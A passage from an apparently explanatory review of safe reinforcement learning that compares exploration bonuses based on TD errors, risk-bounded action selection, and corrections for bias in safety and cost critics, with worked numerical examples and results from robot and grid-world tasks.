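
In that experiment, many states looked identical to the agent, and two equally long paths led to the goal. One path included a state that the agent could recognise, which made the values along that path easier to predict. With controllability, the agent settled on this path sooner. A weight of 0.5 worked better than none, but a very large weight slowed learning because the agent explored too little.

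The hardest task was to keep a simulated helicopter hovering in random wind. The state had 12 dimensions, and the agent chose among 256 combinations of control settings. Gehring and Precup did 50 runs per method and tuned the learning rate for plain Sarsa, which should have favoured it. Both versions with controllability still kept the helicopter in the air significantly longer. A controllability weight (ω) of 50 drastically improved performance early on, but the agent became too cautious and ended with a suboptimal policy. They suggest lowering ω over time.

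They attribute the early gain to how unforgiving the task is. One bad action can crash the helicopter, while keeping it in the air takes many good ones, so a cautious agent survives to collect more data. It also loses little by delaying a risky action, because it will probably face a similar situation again.

### Seeking out large errors

A large TD error can also mean that the agent has something to learn. *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL* (Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues, 2019) builds on this idea with an algorithm called QXplore, which trains two value functions. One predicts reward as usual, and the other uses the first one's absolute TD error as its reward. A policy based on the second function leads the agent to states where the first is wrong, even if they are many steps away. Another policy maximises ordinary reward. Both functions learn from the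 data from both policies, and the designer can deploy the reward-maximising policy without the exploratory one.

Exploring where the TD error is large can lead an agent to rewards it would otherwise miss, but it can also draw the agent into penalized states. In one test of QXplore, a simulated running robot gets 0 while it stays within 1 unit of its starting point, -1 per step outside that range, and 100 per step once it has moved 5 units forward. An ordinary agent learns to stay at the start. QXplore's exploring policy goes further out because the penalties there increase the TD error, and it soon finds the large reward. QXplore strongly outperformed random network distillation, a method that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states.

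The same policy would also learn to crash. If the agent expects 0 and a collision gives -100, the exploring policy receives a reward of 100 for colliding, ten times what it receives for finding an unexpected reward of 10. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call their method "risky" compared with Gehring and Precup's, and say it may not suit tasks where failures have real consequences unless something else constrains the agent. They also suggest rewarding only better-than-expected results. That version solved a similar running task, but performed much worse.

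Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025), in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, made this kind of exploration more stable. An explorer that adds up errors has a reason to avoid finishing the task, since its own reward stops when the episode ends. Their explorer looks for the single largest error on the path ahead instead, with this target:

max( |δ|, γ max X(s′, a′) )

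Here X is the explorer's value function. At each step, the exploring and reward-seeking policies each propose an action, and the agent is more likely to choose the action with the greater advantage, as estimated by the proposing policy's own value function. The explorer also receives a summary of the current reward values as input, because its targets change whenever those values do.

Griesbach and D'Eramo added the method to two standard algorithms and tested them in eight environments, each with three reward schemes, using 20 random seeds. It made little difference when the reward guided the agent at every step. It helped most when the agent was penalized for every action and rewarded only for reaching the goal, so that it could easily settle on doing nothing. In the pendulum task with this scheme, soft actor-critic never reached the goal without the method. The method roughly doubles the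 computation, and the tests measured return but did not count failures.

Griesbach and D'Eramo acknowledge that random rewards could trap an agent that seeks errors. For example, as the agent learns the rest of the grid, errors there shrink toward 0, while the slippery patches keep producing an average error of 5.5. The agent would eventually have little reason to leave the patches.

### Separating randomness from ignorance

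The two approaches conflict because a TD error can come from randomness in the world or from the agent's ignorance. More experience removes only the second kind of error:

| Action | TD error at first | TD error after many tries |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a slippery patch | Large | Large |
| Taking a new route to a good reward | Large | Near 0 |
| Stepping into a new pit | Large | Near 0 |

Once the agent has tried each action a few times, controllability discourages all three, while QXplore encourages them. Controllability may not discourage an action before the first try, because an untried action looks perfectly predictable if the controllability estimates start at 0.

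*Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) describes a way to separate an agent's lack of knowledge from chance. The method trains an ensemble of value networks, each on a different random selection of the data. Every network computes its own TD error for the same recorded transition, and the standard deviation of these errors measures how much the networks disagree. Because they all use the same reward and next state, chance in that transition affects every error equally.

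Suppose the agent leaves a slippery square and happens to receive a reward of 10. If every network has learned the correct values, each computes an error of 11, and the standard deviation is 0. On an unfamiliar transition, three networks might compute errors of -4, 3 and 7, with a standard deviation of about 5.6. The agent therefore stops seeking out the slippery square but keeps exploring the unfamiliar transition.

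Flennerhag and colleagues measure disagreement about TD errors because disagreement about values depends on everything that might happen later, which networks estimate badly. When the value estimates for two consecutive states share a mistake, much of it cancels in the TD error. If both estimates are 10 points too high and γ is 0.99, the TD error is off by only 0.1. Less cancels when the two mistakes differ a lot.

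The exploring policy gets the ordinary reward plus a multiple of this standard deviation. Flennerhag and colleagues tested it on Deep Sea, a task where only one in 2ᴺ policies finds any positive reward on a grid of size N. In a random version, each move also has a 1/N chance of going wrong, after which the agent can't recover within that episode. Of the seven methods compared, only theirs was close to optimal on both versions. On seven Atari games that are hard to explore, it raised the average score by 30% over the baselines. But it scored 5,233 on Montezuma's Revenge, about half the published score for random network distillation.

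The exploration is still unsafe. The method distinguishes the patch from the two unfamiliar actions, but it also rewards the agent for entering a new pit. A designer could subtract the disagreement instead of adding it, but the agent would then avoid the new route as well.

### Caution that fades as evidence accumulates

The agent needs some outside information about danger to tell the new route from the pit before trying either. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that can see which states within a few steps are unsafe, as a robot with short-range sensors might. The agent doesn't know how reliably its actions work, so it could still enter one of those states by accident.

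For every action in every state, the agent counts how often each next state has followed, starting from some initial counts called the prior. The counts give both an estimate of each probability and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. From these, the agent calculates the average risk ρ (rho) of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, assuming that it acts as safely as it can after the first action. It also approximates the standard deviation σ of its belief about that risk. It then computes an upper limit that it can trust with confidence p:

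Φ = ρ + σ √( p / (1 − p) )

At 90% confidence, Φ is the average plus three standard deviations. Suppose an action has led to an unsafe state once in 100 tries, and another has done so 10 times in 1,000. Both have an average risk of 1%, but Φ is about 4% for the first and 1.9% for the second. With a maximum of 3%, the agent may take only the second. Uncertainty about an action's risk therefore raises Φ, but harmless randomness in its outcomes does not.

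The agent chooses among the permitted actions using values from ordinary Q-learning. If no action is permitted, it takes the one with the lowest average risk. The required confidence falls as the agent revisits a state, so it gradually tries actions it knows less about, but never one whose average risk is above the maximum.

The main test was a 20-by-20 grid with a narrow bridge. The agent could see two squares ahead and slipped in a random direction on 4% of its moves. The table gives averages over ten agents, each with five possible actions.

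| Method and prior | Maximum risk | Episodes | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a penalty | None | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |
| Uninformative prior | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Uninformative prior | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weak prior | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate prior | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate prior | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |

Most of the cautious agents also learned faster than Q-learning, which hardly ever crossed the bridge in its first 500 episodes because it failed so often on the way.

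The strict limit backfired for agents with no prior knowledge. When such an agent first came near an unsafe square, every action seemed to carry a risk above 1%, so it picked one at random. If it happened to stay and nothing went wrong, staying looked safer than any other action. It then chose to stay every time and moved only when it slipped. In the first 500 episodes, these agents crossed the bridge fewer than 30 times. A limit of 33% led to far fewer failures per episode because it let them learn what their actions did.

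The weak prior did better than the accurate one at a 1% limit because it overestimated the risk. It set the chance of slipping from a neighbouring square into an unsafe one at 6.25% per move, when the true figure was 1%, so agents using it stayed an extra square away from unsafe squares. But when Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, agents with the same prior and limit crossed the bridge in only 17.6 of 500 episodes.

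Seeing danger two or three steps away isn't always enough to avoid it. In a small Pacman game, the ghost caught the cautious agent in about a quarter of its episodes. Q-learning lost all 1,500 episodes.

### Scoring actions by how much their values move

Shahrooei and Baheri (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Guided Safety in Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, return to the idea that safe actions are predictable. They use optimal transport, a mathematical theory of how to turn one distribution into another at the lowest transport cost. In each state, their program converts the actions' Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and does the same with the actions' latest TD targets. It then finds the lowest-cost way to turn the first set of shares into the second. An action's uncertainty score U is the change in its share divided by the total transport cost, and the agent picks the action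 with the highest Q − βU.

In one example, four actions have values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 and scores of 0.21, 0.37, 0.78 and 0.62. Sarsa would choose the fourth action because it has the highest value. When β = 0.5 and half of each score is subtracted from the action's value, the fourth action's total is about 0.09, and the second action has the highest total, about 0.11.

In all the tests, moving a share from any action to any other costs the same, so the total cost is half the sum of the changes. Dividing by the total cost therefore makes the scores in a state add up to about 2, as in the example, however much the targets differ from the values. The agent can use the scores to find the least predictable action in its current state, but not to judge whether that state is riskier than others.

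Shahrooei and Baheri tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid with slippery squares, where it had an average return of -12.0, compared with -13.4 for Q-learning and -15.7 for Sarsa. They also used a version of cliff walking with traps that force the agent down into the cliff. The average numbers of failures were:

| Cliff-walking setting | Sarsa | Q-learning | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, 2 traps | 72.7 | 61.5 | 21.7 |
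| Small grid, 6 traps | 196.9 | 77.6 | 30.1 |
| Large grid | 523.6 | 362.7 | 196.5 |

In the first setting, the new method had 70% fewer failures than Sarsa and 65% fewer than Q-learning. The paper's text instead gives reductions of 35% for Sarsa and 30% for Q-learning. These look like the percentages of failures that remained, with the two baselines swapped.

The results were weaker on a task where a rover couldn't reliably detect obstacles. The method had 5% fewer failures with three obstacles and 1% fewer with ten, and with ten its average return was worse than that of ordinary Sarsa with eligibility traces.

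### A predictable pit

Shahrooei and Baheri prove that, with a large enough β, their agent spends less of its time in unsafe states than an ordinary agent does. But they define unsafe states as ones with random rewards or transitions, and the proof assumes that actions likely to lead there have higher uncertainty scores than other actions. Really dangerous states may have predictable rewards and transitions, and the actions that lead to them may not have higher uncertainty scores.

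Average absolute error is a poor guide to rare disasters. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 points and otherwise gives 0, its average absolute error is about 2 once the agent has learned its correct value. A slippery square where the agent never loses more than 12 points has an average error of 5.5, so it looks less controllable. The standard deviation is about 32 for the risky action and 6 for the slippery square, which reverses the ranking. Gehring and Precup chose the absolute error because outliers affect it less, but in a safety problem an outlier may be the accident the agent needs to avoid.

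Once the agent has learned the value of a danger that never varies, such as a pit that always gives -100, stepping into it produces no TD error and so has the highest possible controllability. The traps in the cliff-walking test are also predictable, since they always force the agent down. The method's advantage in that test probably came from TD errors early in learning and from the agent's own random steps.

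With a pit worth -100, the low value is usually enough to keep the agent away. But suppose a shortcut always damages the robot, for a penalty of 5, and saves ten steps that each carry a penalty of 1. The agent gains a net 5 points by taking the shortcut, and if the longer route is equally predictable, no value of ω will make it choose that route instead. Mitta and colleagues' agent would reject the shortcut if its sensors marked the damaged state as unsafe, because an action that always leads there has a risk of 1, however predictable the damage is.

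## Errors in the learned values and the corrections for them

Action filters, Lagrange multipliers and recovery policies all rely on learned estimates of danger, which always contain errors. Even errors that average to zero can make an agent less safe, because the agent chooses actions by comparing estimates and so tends to pick one whose danger it has underestimated.

### How selection turns noise into danger

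Suppose five actions each fail with probability 0.10, and a safety critic estimates each probability with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each estimate is correct on average, but the lowest of the five is about 0.04 on average. If the agent picks the action with the lowest estimate and checks that estimate against a threshold of 0.05, the action passes 58% of the time, although its true failure probability is twice the threshold. The chance of passing is 16% with one available action and 97% with twenty.

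Q-learning has the same problem with reward. Its target uses the highest estimate in the next state, which is likely to have a positive error. Thrun and Schwartz identified this bias in 1993, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. If five actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 1.16. Bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier states. If the estimates in every state stay this noisy, the bias b satisfies b = γ(b + 1.16) once it settles, so it is about 10.5 at γ = 0.9 and 115 at γ = 0.99.

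If the bias were equal everywhere, it wouldn't change which action the agent prefers. But it is larger where the estimates are noisier, which is often where the agent has the least experience. *ADDQ* (2025) gives a lower bound for a simple task in which one move leads to a choice among k actions with random rewards. After n episodes, Q-learning's expected overestimation is at least of this order, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards:

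σ √(k log k) / √n

Running four times as many episodes halves this bound, while going from 5 actions to 20 nearly triples it.

Some safety critics, such as Castellano and colleagues', assume the agent will take the safest next action. Their targets use the minimum estimated danger over the possible next actions, so noise in the estimates tends to make these critics underestimate danger. Critics that evaluate the agent's current policy take no minimum, but if that policy is trained to prefer actions with low estimated danger, it also selects actions whose danger is underestimated.

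*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) argues that the harm from a bias depends on the state. In dangerous regions, underestimated costs lead the agent to explore too much, while overestimated costs keep it away. Overestimates also spread less, because the policy tends to avoid actions with high estimated costs. The paper proposes adding an extra cost, based on the agent's memory, to the target and raising it when the estimates are too low. However, overestimates can last longer than underestimates, because the agent avoids the actions that would correct them.

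### Double and ensemble estimates

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, learns two value functions. It uses one to choose the best action in the next state and the other to estimate that action's value. In the five-action example, the second function's estimate for the chosen action averages 0.10, the true value, because its error did not affect the choice.

Double DQN applies this idea to deep Q-learning by using the main network to pick the action and the target network to evaluate it. On 49 Atari games, this cut overestimation by a factor of 3 to 5 and raised the median score by 20%, according to the economics survey. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains that the correction is only partial because the target network is an older copy of the main network and shares many of its errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also warns that Double DQN still depends on the quality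 of the target network.

Clipped double Q-learning trains two networks and uses the lower of their estimates as the next state's value, which makes reward estimates cautious. For danger, the higher estimate is the cautious one, so a programmer who copies the reward critic's code without changing the minimum to a maximum makes the agent less safe. The table shows how often a filter with a threshold of 0.05 would accept one of the five dangerous actions if all the errors were independent.

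| How the agent uses the estimates | Chance of accepting a dangerous action |
|---|---|
| One estimate per action | 58% |
| One estimate picks the action, another checks it | 16% |
| Lower of two estimates | 82% |
| Higher of two estimates | 12% |
| Average of ten estimates | 0.4% |

Using the higher of two estimates also blocks more safe actions. An action with a failure probability of 0.03 would pass the filter 43% of the time instead of 66%.

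With ten estimates, the chance of accepting a dangerous action is likely to be higher in practice than 0.4%, because networks that learn from the same data make similar mistakes. If the ten networks share half the variance of their errors, the chance rises to about 37%. Adding more networks does little to reduce the shared error.

### Estimates that feed their own errors

Errors can also grow without any selection when an agent combines bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation, together known as the deadly triad.

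Suppose a critic has a single parameter w and estimates the danger as w on the path to a ledge and 2w on the ledge. Nothing there is dangerous, so w should be 0, but it starts at 0.01. When the program trains on a step from the path to the ledge with γ = 0.99, the target is 1.98w and the estimate is w. With a step size of 0.1, w grows by 9.8%. When it trains on a step from the ledge to safety, which ends the episode, the target is 0 and w shrinks by 40%.

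If every crossing supplies one step onto the ledge and one step off it, w shrinks to 0. If the program trains on the step onto the ledge at least six times as often as on the step off it, w grows. If it trains only on steps onto the ledge, the estimated failure probability there passes 1 after 42 updates.

Off-policy data can be unbalanced in this way. For example, older policies may have stepped onto the ledge and then turned back, leaving few recordings of what happens when the current policy walks across. Prioritised replay also changes the mix, because it trains more often on transitions with large TD errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that it can focus too much on noisy or unusual transitions.

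A designer can limit the critic's output to between 0 and 1, but its estimates may then show failure as almost certain from harmless states. This resembles the solutions in which every state is rated unsafe, except that here the equation has a correct solution and the updates move away from it. If w starts slightly below 0, the estimates become increasingly negative, which can hide real danger nearby.

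Practical systems often have milder problems. The economics survey describes a 2018 study in which value estimates temporarily spiked by more than 10% in most DQN training runs on 57 Atari games. Such a spike can damage the policy without being visible in the training loss.

When a critic is used as a safeguard, even a temporary error can cause an accident. If an estimated failure risk of 0.06 drops by 20%, it falls below a threshold of 0.05, and the filter accepts an action it should block. The robot may then fall before later updates correct the estimate. Since the training loss may look normal, designers should also compare predicted failures with those in new episodes. This check needs many episodes when failures are rare.

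### Overestimating danger on purpose

SQRL's critic can become too pessimistic because of old data. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, make a critic pessimistic deliberately. They adapt conservative Q-learning, a method that lowers reward estimates for actions missing from the data, and reverse its sign so that it raises estimates of danger. The critic minimises this loss:

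ω × (average danger of recorded actions − average danger of the policy's actions) + ½ × (TD error)²

Both averages are over the critic's own estimates in recorded states, and ω sets the strength of the correction. The loss pushes estimates up for actions that the current policy would choose and down for actions already in the replay buffer. With one table entry per action, minimising it for a fixed TD target changes each estimate from that target by:

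ω × (policy's probability of the action / action's share of the data − 1)

Suppose 90% of the recorded actions in a state are careful and 10% are risky, but the current policy chooses each kind half the time. With ω = 0.02, the risky action's estimate rises by 0.08 and the careful one's falls by about 0.009. If the policy chose the actions in the same proportions as the data, neither estimate would change.

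The correction raises the average estimated danger of the policy's actions, but it can lower the estimates for individual actions. This matters because the filter favors actions with low estimates. At each step, the program draws up to 100 actions from the policy and looks for one below the threshold. According to the paper, the agent takes the action with the lowest estimate among those that pass, or the lowest overall if none do. Choosing the lowest of so many estimates brings back the selection problem. With independent errors like those in the five-action example, the lowest of 100 estimates would average below zero. Nearby actions share errors, so the real effect is probably smaller.

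#### The bound on failure probability

The designer sets a limit χ (chi) on the probability of failing in an episode. After each round of episodes, the program updates the policy but limits how much it can change, and a Lagrange multiplier penalises estimated danger. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is at most:

χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

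The sampling error ζ (zeta) shrinks as the program collects more data. The critic overestimates the policy's added danger by an average of Δ. The limit on how far one update can change the policy is δ, and ε_C is the most that the new policy's choices can change the danger in any state.

The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, a common limit on policy changes, the last term is about 2,800 if ε_C takes its largest possible value of 2. Even if ε_C is only 0.01, the term is 14, and a bound on a probability is informative only if it is below 1. The overestimate Δ would then have to be at least about 0.13 to bring the bound under 1. A critic that overestimates risk by that much could rule out nearly every action.

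Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. If the critic overestimates danger too much, no action passes and the agent would search forever, so they limit the search to 100 draws. The guarantee then fails early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate. They also prove that total failures grow more slowly than the amount of data if the limit χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, but the proof depends on the same bound.

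#### Failures and learning speed

The method needs only a signal that a failure has happened, so the agent still has to fail a few times. It does not need a map of unsafe states or a safe backup policy.

They tested it on five simulated tasks. In two of them, a point-shaped agent and a car each had to reach a goal without staying in traps too long. In another two, a robot arm had to push a block, without toppling it in one task and without moving it out of bounds in the other. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling, and all the methods started with a policy that could already stand. The main comparison used a failure limit of 3% and four random seeds.

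The conservative critic had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods, with similar or better task rewards. One of those methods used an ensemble of safety critics instead of the added training term. That method and constrained policy optimisation also reached almost no failures, but much later in training.

A stricter limit reduced failures in every environment but slowed learning of the task. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' theory predicts the slower learning, because lowering the limit, χ, increases the safety term in their bound on convergence time. Even with the limit set to 0, there were still quite a few failures early on. The average failure rate usually fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

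### A cost estimate that changes with the multiplier

A fixed correction works badly if the bias keeps changing. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found this problem in cost critics that learn alongside a Lagrange multiplier (*Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation*).

The policy is trained to maximise Q − λC, the reward value minus the multiplier times the estimated cost. Errors in the cost estimates have no effect on its choices when λ is 0, but as λ grows, the policy increasingly favours actions whose cost is underestimated. Suppose five actions have equal rewards and a true expected cost of 0.10 each, and the errors have standard deviations of 1 in the reward estimates and 0.05 in the cost estimates. The chosen action's estimated cost then averages 0.10 at λ = 0, 0.059 at λ = 20 and 0.043 at λ = 100.

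A high multiplier λ makes the critic underestimate the policy's cost. If the program updates λ by comparing this estimate with the budget, it may lower λ before the policy is actually within budget. Tessler and colleagues avoid this by updating λ from costs measured over whole episodes.

Zhang and colleagues measured the bias on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with a speed limit and λ fixed at 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. They tried using the lower, the higher and the average of two cost estimates. The critic overestimated costs at some values of λ and underestimated them at others, and none of the three options corrected the bias at every value. The selection effect explains the underestimates but not the overestimates.

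#### Adjusting the ensemble

Their method, adaptive ensemble C-learning, trains N cost networks and changes which of them enter the TD target. An integer K controls the choice. If K is positive, the program leaves out the K lowest estimates and averages the rest, which raises the target. If K is negative, it leaves out the highest ones. To set K, the program runs the current policy in test episodes, compares the costs that follow with the networks' predictions, and feeds the difference to a controller like the one Stooke and colleagues use for the multiplier. (The published update for K needs negative settings, because with positive ones it would increase the bias.)

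Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected bias rises with K if the errors are uniformly distributed and all actions have the same true reward value and cost. With enough networks, raising K can therefore turn an underestimate into an overestimate. The printed lower bound for the highest K is larger than any possible error, apparently because of a sign mistake. With the sign corrected, ten networks and five actions are enough for the bias to be negative or positive, depending on K.

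The method also changes how the program updates the multiplier. A cost budget normally covers a whole episode, but a replay buffer contains states from every stage of an episode. If a policy incurs a total cost of 40 per episode at a steady rate, the average remaining cost over all its states is about 20 without discounting. If the program compared that average with a budget of 25, it would wrongly classify the policy as within budget. Zhang and colleagues therefore store the starting states separately and compare the estimated cost from those states with the budget.

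#### Results on nine robotics tasks

The method has two versions. AECSAC extends soft actor-critic, and AECTQC extends a distributional method that counters overestimation by dropping the highest return estimates. The table compares their rewards with the highest reward among five earlier on-policy methods, counting only those that met the cost limit on average. Results are averages over five seeds, with average costs in brackets.

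| Task | Cost limit | Best earlier reward | AECSAC | AECTQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 1,469 | 1,646 (93.0) | 1,765 (103.17) |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 1,486 | 1,561 (150.8) | 1,464 (141.0) |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 4,578 | 5,102 (18.7) | 4,959 (20.16) |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 36.7 | 45.8 (18.1) | 51.8 (24.1) |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 2,186 | 2,954 (77.9) | 2,826 (80.3) |
| AntCircle | 50 | 763 | 3,636 (48.3) | 4,022 (49.7) |
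| HumanoidCircle | 50 | 593 | 1,936 (48.5) | 1,692 (50.1) |
| PointGoal1 | 3 | 5.8 | 22.2 (2.9) | 8.1 (3.4) |
| CarGoal1 | 3 | 3.5 | 7.4 (1.3) | 4.9 (0.4) |

AECSAC met all nine limits on average and earned more reward than the best earlier method in every task. However, its cost on PointGoal1 averaged 2.9 with a standard deviation of 1.3 across seeds, so some agents probably exceeded the limit of 3. AECTQC was slightly over the limit in four tasks.

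Off-policy methods usually learn more from each interaction, so part of the advantage probably comes from the underlying algorithms. Removing the corrections gives better evidence of their effect. When the program averaged all the networks instead of adjusting K, learning fluctuated more in Walker2d and Swimmer. When it used all replayed states to update the multiplier, the agent was far too cautious in Walker2d and went well over the limit in Swimmer. Using 10, 15 or 20 networks made little difference.

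The designer doesn't have to know the sign of the bias in advance, but the program has to run test episodes with the current policy. These are easy to get in a simulator, but each one may cause an accident on a physical robot.

### States the data do not cover

None of these corrections can recover information missing from the data. If every recorded action is safe, a critic that always predicts 0 fits the data perfectly, and so do all the networks in an ensemble. The networks may all predict that an untried action is safe, even if it leads into a pit.

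In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) accept that the agent will have no data about dangerous states and try to keep it close to actions known to be safe. The designer supplies a behaviour policy that is assumed never to leave a safe set of states. The policy doesn't have to perform well, but it must be random enough to explore that set. The designer can build it from hand-written rules or a controller, or train it to imitate recordings of safe behaviour.

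The agent learns reward values from this policy's data, using this target:

r + γ T ln( Σ p(a′|s′) exp( Q(s′, a′) / T ) )

Here p(a′|s′) is the behaviour policy's probability of each action, after mixing in a small chance of every action. The mixing affects only the calculation, so the agent doesn't take the extra actions while collecting data. The positive number T sets how far the agent can depart from the behaviour policy. A large T gives nearly the average value under that policy, and a small T gives nearly the maximum used in Q-learning.

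Suppose the next state has two safe actions worth 5 and 3, each with a probability of 0.495. A third, untried action has a probability of 0.01 and a badly overestimated value of 20. Q-learning would use 20 as the next state's value. The new formula gives 4.4 with T = 10, but 15.4 with T = 1, because the untried action still dominates the result. The formula therefore protects against such errors only when T is large compared with them.

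The trained policy picks each action with probability proportional to p(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/T). In the example, it would take the untried action about 5% of the time at T = 10 and almost always at T = 1. The agent may therefore enter dangerous states after training even if its training data contain none.

#### Frozen lakes and balanced poles

On a 4-by-4 grid of ice with holes, Lim and colleagues compared their method with ordinary Q-learning, using the same safe behaviour policy for both. Both methods learned policies that reached the goal more often than the behaviour policy, and theirs learned faster and more consistently. The values for stepping into holes stayed at their initial 0 because neither agent ever stepped into one. On this grid, 0 is also the correct value, since the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal.

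In the other task, the agent had to keep a pole balanced on a cart for 500 steps. Lim and colleagues treated angles above 9 degrees as unsafe and ended the episode if the angle exceeded 12 degrees. They derived the behaviour policies from a standard controller and compared the method with up to six others, using five seeds.

With two discrete actions, the method consistently learned to balance the pole for the full episode, while most other methods failed or were unstable. It also learned smoothly with continuous forces when the behaviour policy imitated the controller directly. Among agents that balanced the pole for about 500 steps, those using the new method had the smallest maximum angles. They also had the lowest share of unsafe episodes in almost all settings, but the method did not guarantee that every episode would be safe.

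The method did badly when the force was continuous and the program had to learn the behaviour policy from safe recordings. Its value estimates no longer matched the actual returns, and the agent was too cautious to balance the pole for long. Some of the other methods did better because they went beyond the recorded behaviour. Lim and colleagues attribute their method's poor performance to the imperfect behaviour policy. This limitation is serious because recordings are most useful when nobody can write a good controller by hand.

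### When the dynamics change

A critic trained on plenty of data about falls can still be wrong after the ground or the robot changes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) studies this with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot is trained on flat ground with varied physics and tested on uneven ground, with stronger pushes or with random changes to its actions.

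One critic predicts whether the robot will stay upright for the next H steps. To train it, the program runs the policy and labels each recorded state by whether the robot fell within H steps. This method avoids the deadly triad because it doesn't bootstrap the labels, but it has to record the H steps after each state. An additional loss discourages sudden drops in predicted safety along safe stretches, which links neighbouring predictions somewhat as TD learning does.

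To avoid forgetting rare falls, the program keeps safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and takes 80% of each batch from the unsafe one. This also inflates the estimated risk of a fall. If 1% of the robot's states lead to a fall, such batches multiply the odds of falling by nearly 400, before any other weighting. A state with a 0.1% risk could then get an estimate of about 28%, so a designer can't read the output as a real failure rate.

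The program trains five networks and averages the most pessimistic 40% of their predictions. If predicted safety would drop too far, a filter slightly corrects the action. The correction is weaker when the networks disagree, although an unfamiliar state seems to need a stronger one. With the published settings, this effect is slight in most cases.

The robot stayed upright more often than one trained without a filter or one whose filter used a neural control barrier function, which is learned and limits how fast safety may decline at each step. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps the critic was harder to train and often too cautious. But the list of settings gives a horizon of 5, so it isn't clear which value the main tests used.

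Ju and colleagues also compared the critic's predictions with those of SafeFall, a method for predicting falls in humanoid robots:

| Result under pushes | New critic | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes called safe, flat ground | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Unsafe episodes called safe, uneven ground | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes called unsafe, flat ground | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Safe episodes called unsafe, uneven ground | 6.1% | 1.3% |
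| Average warning before a fall, flat ground | 30 steps | 12 steps |
| Average warning before a fall, uneven ground | 25 steps | 17 steps |

The new critic missed fewer falls but raised more false alarms. On uneven ground, which it hadn't seen in training, it missed more than twice as many falls as on flat ground. The paper reports accuracies of only 55% to 62% for both methods, which are hard to reconcile with these error rates.

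#### State-only and state-action critics

The critic comes in two versions. The state-only version rates states, so the filter needs a model that predicts the next state to evaluate an action. Ju and colleagues use the simulator with its standard settings as this model. The state-action version takes the action as an input and learns its effect from recorded transitions, so the filter needs no model.

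On uneven ground with strong pushes, the standard simulator no longer matches what happens to the robot. In one run, the state-only version predicted that the safety value would drop to about 0.5, but the state the robot reached had a value close to 1, so the filter made corrections the robot didn't need. The same mismatch could hide a real danger. The state-action version kept the robot upright more often in these tests.

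The state-action version did slightly better when random changes to the actions were rare, but the state-only version did better as they became more common. Ju and colleagues explain that the state-action version is more sensitive to this noise because the noisy action is one of its inputs. They still chose the state-action version for the main experiments because it coped better with pushes and new terrain. A designer whose robot has unreliable motors but walks on familiar ground might reasonably choose the state-only version.
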